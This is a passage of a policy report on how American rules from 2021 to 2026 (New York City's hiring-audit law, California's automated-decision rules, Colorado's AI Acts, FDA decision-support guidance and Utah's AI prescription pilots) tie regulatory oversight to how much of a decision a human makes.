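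## 2021–2026: American rules tie oversight to the human's share in the decision

The EU's AI Act exempts some programs because they have little influence on a decision, and the Commission says a person's approval is not enough for a program to qualify. Several American rules depend instead on how much of the decision a person makes. Under some of them, a company can avoid regulation by giving a person a larger share of the decision.

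### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring software for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the software. It does not require anyone to review individual decisions.

A 2020 draft of New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covered statistical systems that automatically filtered job candidates. The final text covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Assist" alone could have covered most hiring software, so the law's scope depended largely on the meaning of "substantially".

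The city's consumer and worker protection department had to define the phrase. Its final rules of April 2023, which Perkins Coie sets out, cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

1. relies on the tool's output alone;
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 30% of the weight and an interview and references 35% each.

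| | Weight | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software score | 30% | 90 | 30 |
| Interview | 35% | 72 | 80 |
| References | 35% | 75 | 80 |
| Weighted total | | 78 | 65 |

Ben did better than Ana on both criteria that have more weight than the software score, but Ana gets the job because her software score is so much higher. The employer could still argue that the tool needs no audit, since no criterion has less weight than the software score.

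The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had included a similar test in its *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022). That version drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*. Civil rights groups objected that the test was narrower than the law. The department widened the definition in another way, by including more kinds of statistical software, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. But it kept the three-part test, and National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most important factor or the only one.

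Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law, used no such software, or gave its score too little weight for the law to apply.

### California moves from "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent about two years writing rules that let people find out how a business used automated technology in important decisions about them, such as hiring or lending, and sometimes opt out. The agency narrowed its definition of that technology twice.

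| Version | The rules cover technology that... |
|---|---|
| 2023 draft | makes or executes a decision, or facilitates a human one |
| 2024 draft | executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially" facilitates it |
| Final rules, 2025 | replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explains the middle version. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor for the person deciding, so the draft covered a score that a manager relied on heavily. The agency's earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss.

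Businesses objected to the draft rules' scope and cost. One commenter in the California Privacy Protection Agency's file argued that the draft would "improperly regulate human decisionmaking", although the legislature had authorised rules only on automated decisions. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), complained that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom also warned the agency about substantial costs.

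The agency then dropped "facilitate". According to the news site CalMatters, the agency estimated that its changes would cut first-year compliance costs for automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from regulating fewer businesses. The figures are strong evidence that cost drove the change, but they leave out any harm to applicants and employees from the lost protection.

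Under California's final rules, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output without human involvement (National Law Review). A decision is excluded if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*). A manager who signs a list of dismissals without reading it does not meet these conditions.

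If a manager reads the list and the personnel files, then follows the software every time, that review probably counts as human involvement in the decision. The employees then lose the right to learn how the business used the software, which might have shown them that the manager always followed it. An article on Consumer Watchdog's site warned that the right to opt out now seems to apply only to decisions that fully replace human judgement.

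The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted references to artificial intelligence from its draft rules. A commenter feared that companies would claim their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that its definition of automated decision-making technology covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by January 2027.

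### Colorado repeals its AI Act before it starts

In 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed a broader law, *Senate Bill 24-205*. It classified an AI system as high-risk if the system made an important decision about someone or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor only had to assist the decision and be *capable* of changing the outcome. Developers and businesses had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most businesses had to assess each system's effects every year.

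Colorado's Act exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", the same phrase as in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. It also exempted systems that detect patterns in past decisions, unless they are meant to change a completed human assessment without "sufficient human review". Legislators had considered a third exemption, for systems that improve the result of finished human work. It appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) but not in its later *SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024). Unlike the EU's exemptions, Colorado's can apply to systems that profile people.

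None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged the Act. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. The replacement, not yet in force in early December 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

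The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Narrow procedural tasks remain exempt only if they neither generate a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence the decision.

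ZwillGen points out that Colorado, unlike California, has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. A company might still argue that its software does not materially influence the outcome if a reviewer exercises independent judgement on every case.

The definitions differ most when a manager reads both an applicant's file and a software score before rejecting the applicant.

| Rule | Does it cover the software? |
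|---|---|
| New York City, 2023 | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules them |
| California draft, 2024 | Yes, if the score is a key factor |
| California, final | No, if the manager meets the three conditions |
| Colorado, 2024 | Yes, because the score could change the outcome |
| Colorado, 2026 | Yes, if the score does affect the outcome |

Colorado's new law lets people who receive an unfavourable decision ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". Few other laws address automation bias so directly. But the attorney general would have trouble proving that a reviewer defaulted to the output in a particular case, since a reviewer may agree with the output because it is right.

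The business must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required human review of an appeal if it was technically feasible, which it nearly always is. A large bank could probably afford to have someone reread a loan file, but a company that screens thousands of applicants for temporary jobs might say that it could not. Colorado lets a business withhold human review because of its cost, without presenting the software as more reliable.

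The law also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology from its definition of an important decision. If a program wrongly flags a benefits applicant's identity as false, the agency may be able to reject the application without offering a review. The 2024 Act exempted anti-fraud software only when it was not a substantial factor in an important decision.

### Software that advises doctors

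American medical law had linked regulation to human judgement well before these state laws. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain the four conditions. The software must:

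1. not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
2. display or analyse medical information;
3. support a health professional or give them recommendations;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

To qualify for the exemption, a program must show the doctor the basis for its recommendation, such as the guideline and test results it used, however accurate it is. Congress set no limit on the error rate, so a program that suggests a poor drug can still qualify. The exemption therefore relies on the doctor to notice a bad recommendation. The Pakistani trial of diagnostic advice from a chatbot suggests that many doctors will not.

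In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer, and that they have less chance to question it when time is short. The FDA generally counted software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it was meant for urgent decisions.

Critics argued that the rule forced developers to add artificial options where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment (Frier Levitt). The objection is fair, because adding two inferior drugs to a list does not make the first easier to check. The list may even give the false impression that the doctor made a choice.

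On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still interprets the statute the same way. Such software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law.

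The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". A program might recommend one blood pressure drug because its developer believes only that drug suits the patient. If a second drug would also suit the patient, the program should not benefit from the policy. But the developer is the first to judge whether one would, and a doctor who sees only one drug has less reason to think of another.

Lawyers describe the guidance's treatment of automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the test of whether software merely gives recommendations. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says that the guidance still warns about the bias and treats software for urgent decisions as a device. Both can be right if the FDA now considers these issues under the fourth condition, because a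 doctor with no time cannot review a recommendation independently. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* also links the remaining warning to lack of time.

The FDA also relaxed what developers must explain. A summary of the software's approach now only has to give clinicians enough to understand the basis of the recommendation (Mondaq). Through these changes, the FDA places more trust in clinicians, but it does not base that trust on evidence that the software has become more accurate or that clinicians have become better at catching its mistakes.

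### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried a different approach, in which doctors check the software less as it proves reliable. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues adults initial prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the details.

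| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports more frequent checks, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and patients with severe acne must see a doctor.

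The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends certain state rules for the pilot but expressly withholds the state's endorsement of the software. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output, which gives the company a financial reason to find errors that physicians miss.

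The pilot comes closer than the other American rules discussed here to using measured accuracy as a reason for less human review. But 100 patients are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A system whose true disagreement rate with physicians is 10% would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If one patient in 500 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

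Physicians' agreement with the AI can also make it seem more accurate than it is, because physicians who see its prescription first may approve a choice they would not have made themselves. To test both the reviewers and the software, the state could have a physician prescribe without seeing the system's choice, then compare the two prescriptions.

Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions, has stricter thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions before the checks loosen, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the company moves to monthly samples. Raising the threshold as the checks loosen makes sense because errors are then more likely to reach patients.

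In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). State officials replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), and the pilot continued. The health law professor Michelle Mello considered its staged physician checks meaningful safeguards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

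Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose this but want standards comparable to those for doctors. However, the acne system needs to be good at only one small part of medicine, whereas a medical student has to pass examinations across all of it.

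Utah can waive only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needed federal permission (ASCO AI in Oncology). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Can accuracy justify less review?

There is now strong evidence that AI can outperform doctors at some tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

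| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

If these rates held in a hospital, a rule that let physicians overrule the system freely could harm patients. The system would diagnose 80 out of 100 emergency cases correctly. If physicians corrected 5 of its 20 mistakes but replaced 8 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones, accuracy would fall to 77%.

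Those reviewer figures are invented, because the published study compared the AI with physicians and did not test what happens when physicians check its work. It also used simulated patients, who answer questions consistently, while a real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to speak. Diagnosis is only part of the job, since somebody must also choose a treatment and follow the patient's progress. The results come from one system, so they do not show that a hospital's cheaper program or Utah's acne software is equally good.

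A regulator could still use the same method to decide how much review a particular system needs, by adding a group of doctors who check the system's answers. That group might perform best for some diseases and worst for others.

### Insurance denials need a person

By contrast, California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances. The insurer must also review the software's performance periodically, but a professional must still make the decision even if the software performs well.

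The law lets insurers approve care automatically. In 1992, the European Commission also distinguished between automatically approving and refusing loans. An automatic approval can waste money or expose a patient to unnecessary treatment, but a wrong denial more directly harms a patient who needs an operation, and it saves the insurer money.

Requiring a doctor to make the decision does not guarantee that the doctor will review the claim carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 requires the professional to evaluate the individual case, so a signature alone is not enough. But it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so enforcement depends on regulators checking how insurers' doctors work.

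Arizona's 2025 law on insurance denials requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any source. The law therefore treats a nurse's recommendation the same as a computer's, which fits the Dutch finding that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert.

### Trusting the machine or the person beside it

These rules reduce oversight for different reasons, and only Utah's relies mainly on how well the software performs.

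| Rule | When oversight falls away or loosens | What lawmakers rely on |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Another criterion counts at least as much as the score | The employer's other criteria |
| California privacy rules | A qualified person analyses the output | The person |
| Colorado, 2026 | The software's role is trivial or clerical | The software's small influence |
| Cures Act | A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation | The clinician |
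| Utah | The software meets safety targets | The software's measured performance |

The exemptions that rely on human review require less proof than Utah's. A California business does not have to show that its managers catch errors, and a developer can use the Cures Act exemption without testing whether doctors reject bad advice. Under Utah's standard, a business would have to show how often the reviewers corrected the software's decisions and how often they made them worse.

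The two kinds of exemption also reward different behaviour. Nolla Health can reduce its physicians' workload only by collecting evidence about its software. An employer in California can avoid the automated decision rules by hiring a capable reviewer, even if the software is untested and the reviewer rarely disagrees with it.
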